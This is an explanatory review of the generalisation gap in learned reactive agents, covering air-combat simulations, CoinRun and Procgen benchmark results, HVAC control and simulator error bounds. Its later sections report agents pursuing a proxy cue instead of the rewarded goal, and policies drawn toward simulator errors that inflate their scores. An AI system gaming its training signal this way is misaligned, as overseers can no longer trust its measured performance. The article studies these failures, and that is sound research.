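# The generalisation gap between training and testing environments in learned reactive agents

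## What is a learned reactive agent, and what is the generalisation gap?

A reactive agent is a program or robot that chooses each action from what it observes at that moment, without remembering earlier moments or looking ahead. Engineers can write its behaviour by hand or let a learning algorithm find it through practice, usually in a simulation simpler than the environment where the agent will work. An agent trained this way often scores lower in that environment than it did in training. Researchers call this difference the generalisation gap, and they study it in video games, robotics, driving and military simulation.

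Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer Learning of Air Combat Behavior*, let two simulated F-16 fighters practise against a single enemy until their win rate stopped rising, and then sent the same pair against two enemies. The fighters were computer-generated forces, the military term for simulated aircraft or units that software controls in a training simulator. Each followed if-then rules. One rule made the aircraft fire a missile at any enemy on the radar within 80 kilometres if it had one left, and another made it turn right by 180 degrees when the aircraft detected an incoming missile. The fighters learned which rules to use from a prepared stock. Their first fights against two enemies tested whether rules that worked in one environment would still work in another.

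### Acting on the present observation

Blair (2018), in the university lecture slides *Reactive Agents*, defines reactive agents as agents that cannot remember, plan or reason logically, and that choose their next action from their current perception using a policy or a set of simple rules. His examples include small robots with three rules: drive forward normally, turn away from an obstacle to the left or right, and keep driving forward if the obstacle is directly in front. These robots clean up scattered pucks, although none of their rules involves pucks or tidying. More formally, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls an agent memoryless if its policy depends only on the last observation.

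A neural network can be reactive in the same sense. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes a reactive policy that produces its action from a single forward pass, which is one sweep of calculation from the network's input to its output. It contrasts this with a planner, which takes time to work out a sequence of future actions. The network may contain millions of adjustable numbers while the rule list fits on a page, but both are functions from an observation to an action. An agent stops being reactive when it carries an internal record from one moment to the next, as a recurrent network does, or when it searches through possible futures before acting. The F-16 rule that uses the missile count is still reactive, because the agent reads the number of remaining missiles off the aircraft when it decides and doesn't need to remember having fired.

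The drawback of this restriction is that the agent must respond in the same way whenever different pasts lead to the same present observation. *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) makes this point about robots that act only on their current camera views. For example, a reactive agent flying a fighter responds to an empty radar screen in the same way whether it has just lost an enemy from the radar or never had one on it.

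### From one environment to many

The agents discussed here mostly learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The environment gives rewards for some actions and penalties for others, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. One run from start to finish, such as a single air fight, is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return.

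The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

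$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite when episodes have no fixed end. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a policy that observes the full state loses nothing by ignoring the past. If the policy sees only part of the state, as on a radar picture with blind spots, memory can help.

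An ordinary Markov decision process describes one environment, and the generalisation gap needs at least two. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the standard reference on the subject, therefore builds on the contextual Markov decision process. Each state has two components, $s = (s', c)$, where $s'$ changes from moment to moment and the context $c$ is drawn at the start of the episode and stays fixed until the end. A context can be the random seed that generates a maze, a friction coefficient, an aircraft type or an opponent's tactics. It can affect the rewards, transitions, observations and starting states, but not the set of available actions. In the F-16 experiment, the context was the lone enemy's tactic, which it picked from three options and flew for the whole fight.

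If the agent can observe both the context and the rest of the state, the contextual model is an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. If it cannot observe the context, an agent with memory may still infer it from earlier parts of the episode. Kirk and colleagues allow for this by defining the policy so that it may use the whole history of observations and actions. A reactive policy uses only the latest observation. When two contexts produce the same observation but call for different actions, a reactive agent has to get one of them wrong or settle for a compromise.

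### The gap as a formula

Write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ for the distributions that supply the training and test contexts. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[J(\pi, c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[J(\pi, c)\right],$$

the average return over training contexts minus the average return over test contexts. The same policy stands in both terms. It gets no practice in the test contexts, and this is what "zero-shot transfer" means.

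Transfer with further learning differs from zero-shot transfer, and the air combat work measured both. *Calculated Moves*, Toubman's (2020) doctoral thesis, separates initial performance, the average win rate in the first encounter of a new scenario, from final performance, the average win rate over the last 30 encounters, after the agents have continued learning there. Only initial performance is zero-shot. In each new scenario, the thesis also compares agents that have earlier experience with agents that have none, whereas the generalisation gap compares one agent's performance in its training and testing environments. An experienced pair of fighters can therefore start well ahead of novices in a new scenario and still win far less often than before.

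A training method can shrink the gap without improving results in the test world, just by making the training score worse. Suppose that a win counts 1 and a loss 0, so that the average return is the win rate. Agent A wins 80% of its fights in training and 50% in the test world, while agent B wins 55% and 50%. The gaps are 30 points and 5 points, but the two agents do equally well in the test world. Kirk and colleagues would prefer B in a tie like this, because an agent whose results hardly changed between two worlds gives more assurance about a third. That seems reasonable if the third world is likely to be even less like the training world. But A does at least as well as B in both measured worlds, and B's gap may be small because it learned less.

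An agent that acts at random and wins 20% of its fights in both the training and testing environments has a gap of zero. Keshari (2026) therefore argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers should interpret every gap in light of the return of a random policy on the same levels.

Subtracting one average return from another also makes sense only if a point of reward means the same in both environments. In drone racing it does not, because the reward scale varies between tasks, as *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) points out. The paper instead scores the drone on each unseen track by how fast it completes the course, gives it zero if it fails, and averages the scores over the tracks. Regret, the best return achievable in a context minus the agent's return there, would account for differences in difficulty,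 but it requires computing the best return, which is not feasible for a large number of tracks. The same paper finds no consensus on how to measure generalisation in reinforcement learning. The survey by Kirk and colleagues recommends looking first at test performance on a specific, named problem and using the gap as a supplement, and the example of A and B suggests that this is the right order.

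### Near tests and far tests

A test is in-distribution when the test contexts come from the same source as the training contexts. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds, the agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. A test is out-of-distribution when the contexts come from a different source. The classic example is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to work in the real world. The reality gap is the part of the generalisation gap caused by differences between a simulator and the system it simulates.

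When the context consists of numbers that the experimenter can set, test conditions can be divided more finely. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy that trains with friction anywhere between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity anywhere between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, since training covered that case. They call a test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because training included both values but never together. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training ranges. They think standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to extrapolate at all, as there is no reason for a policy to behave correctly at values absent from its training. Extrapolation would require prior knowledge, built-in structure or adaptation during the episode.

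They also rank going beyond the range of an ordered quantity, such as a count or a coefficient, as easier than meeting a new value of something with no natural order. By that ranking, a second enemy is a milder change for the F-16s than a tactic that no enemy used in training. The ranking is a considered judgement, though, and a large step along an ordered scale could easily harm performance more than a new tactic that resembles an old one.

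### What can differ between the two worlds

| What changes | Where it enters the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | observations | new colours, another camera angle, a noisier radar |
| Dynamics | transition function | other friction, another aircraft type |
| Starting states | starting distribution | a new maze layout, aircraft that begin closer together |
| Number of entities | starting distribution and state space | two enemies in place of one |
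| Other agents | transition function, if the model treats them as part of the environment | an enemy that evades missiles |
| Reward | reward function | a new destination for a vehicle |

Several of these usually change together. Moving from a simulator to reality can alter both the dynamics and the appearance, so *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) lists it as a special case of the contextual model.

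Research has not covered these kinds of change evenly. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 varied the starting states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, since rearranging or repainting a simulated world is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. They also left out research in which several agents learn together, noting that other players could in principle count as part of the dynamics but that the methods in that field differ. The changes that matter most to a fighter agent, a new opponent or a new aircraft, were therefore among those that general benchmarks then tested least.

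A single row can contain quite different problems. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents in a small grid world of four rooms, where the starting state sets the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways. The agents trained on 40 such starts. One test set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached every test start during training. Another also changed the doorways, so the agent could not have reached those starts during training. Both sets count as "new starting states", but an agent that explored its training worlds thoroughly could already have practised everything in the first.

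Kirk and colleagues claim in their survey that "improving generalisation" is underspecified until someone names the kind of change. Suppose that a training method makes a fighter agent ignore the strength of radar echoes. The agent will probably cope better with a noisier radar, but it will cope worse with an enemy that releases decoys if echo strength is what distinguishes a decoy from an aircraft. The method therefore has no single effect on generalisation. Kirk and colleagues support the claim by analogy with the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats the others on average over all possible problems. They offer no proof for the contextual setting, and the worlds that engineers care about are far from arbitrary. These worlds share their physics, for example, and a method that relies on such regularities can do well in many of them, but it will fail where the regularities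 don't hold. If the control stick works in reverse in the test world and no observation reveals it, a reactive policy that depended on steering to fly well in training will steer the wrong way, and it has no memory with which to detect the reversal.

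## How large is the gap on standard tests, and what do the numbers mean?

Most published measurements of the gap come from video games with generated levels, such as the Procgen games. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones without further training. Both sets come from the same generator, so the test is in-distribution and fairly mild. Even so, agents that almost never failed on the hundred levels they trained on failed a third of the new ones.

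### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained that result with CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin brings the only reward, so the average return measures the share of levels solved. Because the coin is always at the right end, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that just moves right. Playing well depends on the character's speed, which a single image doesn't show, so the researchers painted the speed into a corner of each image. An agent with no memory could then play well.

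The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps using Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers ran each experiment five times with each of two image-processing networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

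| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Gap | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
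| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

IMPALA's gap closes because its score on unseen levels rises by more than 30 points while its training score hardly changes. With the small network, about a third of the narrowing comes from a worse training score. The small network trained on 16,000 levels solves 88% of unseen levels, while IMPALA trained on 4,000 solves 96%. Their gaps are about the same, so comparing only the gaps would miss this difference.

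The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends heavily on the game. In a second test, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the cells around it. This requires memory, so Cobbe and colleagues added a recurrent layer to the network. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still more than 5 points at 32,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000. Agents with memory can therefore also have a large gap, and the 4,000 levels that were almost enough in CoinRun are not a general threshold.

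### Procgen

Results from one game are weak evidence about a whole field, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun. In miner, the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. In heist, it collects coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem. Procgen is suitable for measuring reactive agents because its designers kept the need for memory low, and agents with and without memory scored about the same in the standard versions. The games have a hard setting, for which the recommended protocol is 500 training levels and 200 million training steps, and an easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps.

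In the hard setting, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, the training score rose once the set grew beyond a certain size. With image classifiers, the training score usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the natural mix of easy and hard levels acts as an unplanned curriculum. If they are right, the wider gap at small sizes and the lower training score at middling sizes both come from skills that don't carry over even from one training level to the next.

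The researchers also copied the long-standing way of testing agents on Atari games. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only when it finished one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Some of the Procgen gaps were small only because the agents played badly on both the training and test levels. A raw return alone doesn't show this, because 3 points may be a good score in one game and a poor one in another.

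### A random player on the same levels

In September 2026, Keshari made the comparison with random play discussed earlier for eight of the games. For each game, Keshari trained six agents with PPO on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, three with each of two image networks. The agents then played their training levels and 100 unseen ones. A player that chose at random among the 15 available actions played the same levels, and Keshari calls its average return the floor.

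A policy of this kind gives a probability for each of the 15 actions. The tester then chooses each action either by drawing one according to these probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (greedy choice). Keshari scored every agent both ways. The average returns on unseen levels were as follows.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
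| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the sampled policy scores five times as much as random play, while the greedy version of the same trained network scores half as much as random play. This happened in all six runs. No fixed correction can convert scores from one rule to the other, because greedy choice did better than sampling in every fruitbot run. Greedy choice plausibly does badly in miner because it can repeat a failing move forever, whereas sampling would eventually pick a different one, though the study doesn't isolate this mechanism.

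Keshari also tested a rival explanation for the greedy scores. Several of the 15 actions have the same effect in miner, so a preference for going left may be split three ways and lose to a less favoured move. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing didn't improve the greedy scores. This is only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because some actions are equivalent in one situation and different in another.

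The rule for choosing actions changes the gap as well as the score. In Miner, the gap is 1.55 points with sampling and 0.61 with greedy choice. The greedy agent has the smaller gap even though it plays worse than chance on new levels, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that an agent generalises better. In Heist, the greedy gap of 0.71 is the difference between returns of 1.16 and 0.45, both below the floor.

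Heist is also the clearest case of learning that doesn't transfer to new levels. Three of the games had a longer run of 25 million steps. In heist, this raised the sampled score on the training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, where random play scores 3.54. The score on unseen levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still no better than random play at 3.15. Each heist level is worth 10 points or nothing, so after the longer run the agents finished about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones, while random play finished about 32% of the new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which results in fewer and larger updates, so the rise in the training score may not be due to the extra practice alone.

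Random play is a weak baseline, though. In coinrun, the sampled agents collected the coin in about 57% of unseen levels, compared with 33% for random play. But in the original Procgen paper, a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the screen blanked out scored 5 points in easy coinrun, equivalent to collecting the coin in half the levels. The sampled agents did only slightly better than that. Keshari acknowledges that such a baseline would be stricter, and by that standard the results in dodgeball, bigfish and bossfight are also close to zero.

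Researchers seem mostly to have let their software's existing settings determine whether agents sample actions or play greedily. Keshari read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine, the test code inherits this behaviour from a default or from the training loop rather than setting it explicitly. Six of the eleven report a running average over test episodes played during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy. These practices don't make the published figures wrong, and the audit found no project that measured its training and test scores by different procedures, but a reader often has to open the code to find out which policy a score describes.

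The study is a preprint by a single author, so its results deserve limited weight. It tests one algorithm on half the games, only in the easy setting, and trains for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. Agents that train for longer often become more decided in their choices, which should make the two rules agree more closely, as they nearly do in starpilot. The author also chose the statistical tests after seeing a first round of results. Still, the comparison on miner is hard to dismiss because it uses the same networks on the same levels. The failure on heist also has some outside support. By Keshari's reading of a graph in the original Procgen paper, PPO's return on unseen heist levels in the easy setting ended near 2, below the random floor measured here.

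### Where Procgen scores stand in 2026

The easy protocol of 200 levels and 25 million steps is still in common use, so new results can be compared with old ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.40 on unseen levels across the suite, against 0.33 for the original PPO agents. On this scale, 0 is the blind player's score and 1 is roughly the best possible return. The new agents estimate the value of each action with several networks, with each network used to check another's choices. The score for the median game rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, while the average over the middle half of the games rose from 0.27 to 0.39. Chen and colleagues found the largest gains in games with frequent rewards, such as bigfish and starpilot. Chaser, heist and maze remained difficult.

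The protocol limits both the levels and the amount of practice, so a score of 0.40 after several years of research measures how much an agent learns within those limits and doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stalled. Cobbe and colleagues gave PPO far more practice to set the top of the scale for starpilot and fruitbot. They ran it for 8 billion steps, 320 times the easy budget, and judged the resulting play to be very close to optimal.

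Other recent work tries to improve generalisation from the same 200 levels by making the agent ignore most of the screen. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods use a separate network to decide what to hide, and that this network may fail on an unfamiliar screen. They build the hiding into the policy instead. The policy compares parts of the image in pairs, a learned mask switches most of these comparisons off, and a penalty pushes the share that stay active towards 5%. Over ten runs per game, the method did significantly better than standard PPO on 100 unseen levels. The gain was large in dodgeball, where the next move depends on a few things near the player. The method would probably help less in a maze, where the right turn can depend on distant walls.

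Some Procgen scores do not measure generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports returns for all 16 games with greedy action choice, but on the same 200 levels used for training. This is a legitimate way to compare how well two algorithms learn, and the study labels the levels correctly, but a reader who knows Procgen as a generalisation benchmark could easily mistake the scores for results on unseen levels. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) define an agent's generalisability as its average reward on unseen levels alone. Their CoinRun agents trained on only 20 levels for 150,000 steps and were then tested on 500 new ones. By that definition, an agent that plays poorly everywhere can get the same score as one that has memorised its 20 training levels.

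### Heating houses that the agent has never seen

Procgen varies the layout and look of a game's levels but not the rules, whereas *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) varies the dynamics. Its benchmark has 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices, in which the agent controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Within a type, the buildings can differ in size, windows, insulation, air leakage and climate. Separate tests change the target temperature, the equipment the agent can operate, or the type of building.

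The most relevant test uses houses modelled on those of Québec. The agent must keep the indoor temperature at 21°C for 90 winter days, and its reward falls with the square of each deviation. The researchers trained 100 specialists, each on one of the test houses. They also trained two other kinds of agent on different houses, with a new house every episode, and tested them on the same 100 houses. One kind received only ordinary readings, such as the weather, the time and the room temperature. The other also received a few facts about the building, including its floor area and year of construction.

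The specialists did best, by a margin that Taboga and colleagues call substantial but show only in a chart. Agents given the facts about the building came second, as one would expect of reactive agents that can observe their context. All three kinds kept the temperature near the target in most houses, but the agents trained on other houses, unlike the specialists, failed badly in a few. The study mainly compares medians, which a handful of cold houses among 100 barely affect, so a building owner would care more about the spread of results than about the medians.

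This measure is closer to regret than to the generalisation gap defined earlier. It compares different agents in one set of houses, not one agent in two sets, and it uses the return of a specialist for each test house as an estimate of the best achievable return. That estimate can be poor. In a smaller trial with eight houses, specialists with the same temperature target beat a conventional rule-based controller in all eight in one season and lost to it in all eight in the other. When a specialist has learned badly, comparing an agent with it understates how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return.

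Taboga and colleagues also trained a single policy on four building types at once, using a network that accepts varying numbers of rooms and machines as input. The policy beat the rule-based controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings on which it was tested. This shows that one policy can work across quite different equipment, but not yet that it is a good replacement for the rule-based controller.

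### What a reported gap has to state

Researchers who report a gap should also give both scores, the number of training levels, the difficulty setting and the amount of training, because the CoinRun figures show how much each score depends on the levels and the network. They should also state that the test levels were new to the agent. Keshari adds that both scores should come from the same finished version of the policy, use the same stated rule for choosing actions, and be reported with the return of random play on each set of levels. Where a blind policy does well, as in coinrun, its score is a more informative reference than that of random play.

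The choice of test levels can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. When Keshari compared two image networks on unseen heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on which random selection of levels the agents played. Researchers should fix that selection and their statistical tests before looking at the results, and correct for the number of games they test.

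All this can be reported briefly. On heist, for example, PPO agents were trained for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. With sampled actions, they scored 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on 100 unseen ones, while random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 respectively. The 3.94-point gap alone doesn't show that the agents did no better than chance on the unseen levels.

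## Why does behaviour learned in a simple world fail in a richer one?

The heist agents learned to finish most of their training levels but did no better than random play on new ones. We can't tell from scores like these what failed to carry over. Memorising levels is one explanation. When the test world differs in kind from the training world, the policy may also fail because it follows a cue that no longer leads to the reward, drifts into situations it never practised, depends on a mistake in the simulator, or meets other agents that act in unfamiliar ways.

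### A cue that stops predicting the reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether CoinRun agents head for the coin or just run right in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks without memory on the ordinary game, with the coin at the right end, and then put it at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

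In training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions and earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by reward alone, so nothing in the training levels could have favoured either goal. The network then learns whichever is easier. Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute goal to use simpler features than the intended goal or to earn reward more often along the way. A fighter agent whose enemy always starts to the north could likewise learn to fly north.

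The raw score can hide this failure because an agent that runs to the end of a level will often bump into the coin on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may just come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

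Langosco and colleagues also checked which cue the agent was following. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to approach the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it walked through and kept going right. The training algorithm, PPO, trains both a policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different cues from the same levels.

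In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. It isn't clear which behaviour should count as wrong, because a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have given exactly the same rewards in training as one who wanted it to seek yellow things.

More varied training levels help, but how much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The agent needed more variety in a maze with a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner, the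 agent kept using the corner as a cue until that region was quite large.

A few training levels in which the cue and the real goal call for different behaviour may not be enough to rule out a policy that follows the cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that explains why. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that follows the cue can lose at most 1 in each of them and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training also stops short of the best possible return, by an amount $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that follows the cue everywhere falls within that margin. For example, if 1% of levels are exceptions and training ends within 0.02 of the optimum, the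 training score can't rule such a policy out. The theorem establishes only that training could end with this policy, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore built three small grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of exceptional training levels, where the usual cue fails, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on exceptional levels. When they drew training levels at random, agents in two of the worlds followed the wrong cue until exceptions made up about 10% of training. In the third world, 1% was enough to prevent this. They also tried training more often on levels with high regret. A policy that follows the cue has high regret precisely where the cue fails, so this method selects the exceptional levels without anyone having to identify them. In the world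 where the cheese usually lies in a corner, every version of the method worked with 1% exceptions.

The best version worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, but it found the highest possible return in each level with a solving algorithm that designers seldom have. When the researchers estimated that return from the agent's own best attempts, the same version did worse than drawing levels at random in the world with keys and chests. The estimates are unreliable there because high returns are hard to reach by luck. The method also needs training software that can produce exceptional levels and a reward that is correct in them, and a designer who never thought of moving the coin may have neither.

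### Small errors that add up

A policy is most reliable in the states it met often in training. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of leaving them. The chance that it leaves them at some point in an episode of 300 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} = 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If the chance per step falls to 0.1%, the result is 26%. An agent that looks almost perfect at each step can still end up somewhere unfamiliar in most long episodes.

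How long an agent spends in unfamiliar states depends on whether it can return to familiar ones. If it never returns, it spends an average of 206 of the 300 steps in unfamiliar states. If it has a 20% chance of returning at each step, the average is about 14. So the ability to recover can matter as much as the size of the original error. These calculations treat every step alike, but in real episodes the risk varies. A fighter aircraft, for example, is more likely to enter an unfamiliar state in a tight turn than in level flight.

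This problem is best known from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recordings of an expert. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, learned to steer a van by copying human drivers. Because human drivers keep to the road, recordings of them contain hardly any examples of how to return from its edge. Once a network drifts there, its next action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes it further off course. In a later method called DAgger, the trained network drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. Only the collection of states changes, not the network or the expert, so if driving improves, the missing states were at least part of the problem.

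Reinforcement learning gives some protection because the agent makes its own mistakes during training and practises recovering from them. But it practises only the mistakes that its training world produces. A fighter that learned in still air has never had to correct for a gust, so in windy air it is more likely to leave its familiar states and less likely to get back. This is also why it mattered whether the agent in the four-room worlds of Weltevrede and colleagues could have reached the test starting states during training.

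Langosco and colleagues built a small, artificial model of this failure in a grid world. They considered a policy that had memorised the route from one fixed start to the goal and acted at random everywhere else. On its usual route, it looked as competent as a policy that could find the goal from anywhere, but it got stuck when they moved the start. They then quantified the difference between being lost and heading for the wrong place by calculating how likely each path was to come from a goal-directed agent rather than an arbitrary rule. The probability was 7% for the stuck policy and over 99.9% for a policy that walked confidently to the goal's old location.

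### Errors in the simulator

A policy can also fail because the simulator was wrong about what its actions would do. A result called the simulation lemma limits how much this can cost. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the original version, which holds for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$:

$$\left|V^{\pi}_s - \hat V^{\pi}_s\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

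Here $V$ is the policy's expected return in the real system and $\hat V$ is its expected return in the simulator, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. In this form, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the largest errors in the rewards and transitions. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) defines the transition error for each state and action as the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of all possible next states. A transition error of 0.01 therefore means that the simulator puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states.

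With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 and perfect rewards, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5.$$

The bound is 49.5 out of a highest possible return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so a policy that earns 80 in the simulator might earn as little as 30.5 in reality. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1 to the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this difference to the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that count. The transition term grows with the square of the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same transition error gives a bound of 0.45 out of a possible 10, or 4.5% instead of 49.5%.

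These are worst-case figures, so 49.5 is not a forecast. The agent would lose that much only if it met the largest error at every step and each error replaced an excellent future with a worthless one. If the simulator sends an aircraft ten metres too far to the left and nothing depends on its position, the actual loss is zero.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. As *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* points out, the standard proof lets the simulator misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. With a transition error of 0.05 the formula gives 247.5, although no policy can lose more than 100. One can avoid the excess by counting each departure only once. Imagine the real system and the simulator running side by side. With a transition error of 0.01 they part ways with a probability of at most 0.005 per step, so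 they still agree after $t$ steps with a probability of at least $0.995^t$. The difference in return is then at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t\left(1 - 0.995^t\right) = \frac{1}{1-0.99} - \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.995} \approx 33.1.$$

This sum adds discounting to the earlier one about leaving familiar states. It assumes the agent never returns to them, and it is still a worst case.

A simulator's errors affect a policy's value only if they occur in situations the policy reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) includes a proof that the difference in a policy's value between a simulator and the environment it models equals a discounted sum of one-step errors over the states and actions the policy visits. Training can steer the policy towards errors in its favour, because they raise its score in the simulator. Suppose that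 a simulated missile never misses when the aircraft fires it from one odd angle. A policy that has practised for millions of fights may use that angle every time, yet a comparison with ordinary flight data would show an accurate simulator, because a pilot who flies normally would hardly ever find the angle.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in another field, drawing on the advice of 25 specialists who met at an online workshop in November 2025. The agents it discusses defend a simulated computer network by scanning, isolating or restoring machines while an attacker tries to take them over. Training in a simple simulator takes little computing power, but such simulators contain artefacts, which are features with no counterpart in a real network. An agent that learns from these artefacts may do very well in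 the simulator and then behave poorly and unpredictably outside it.

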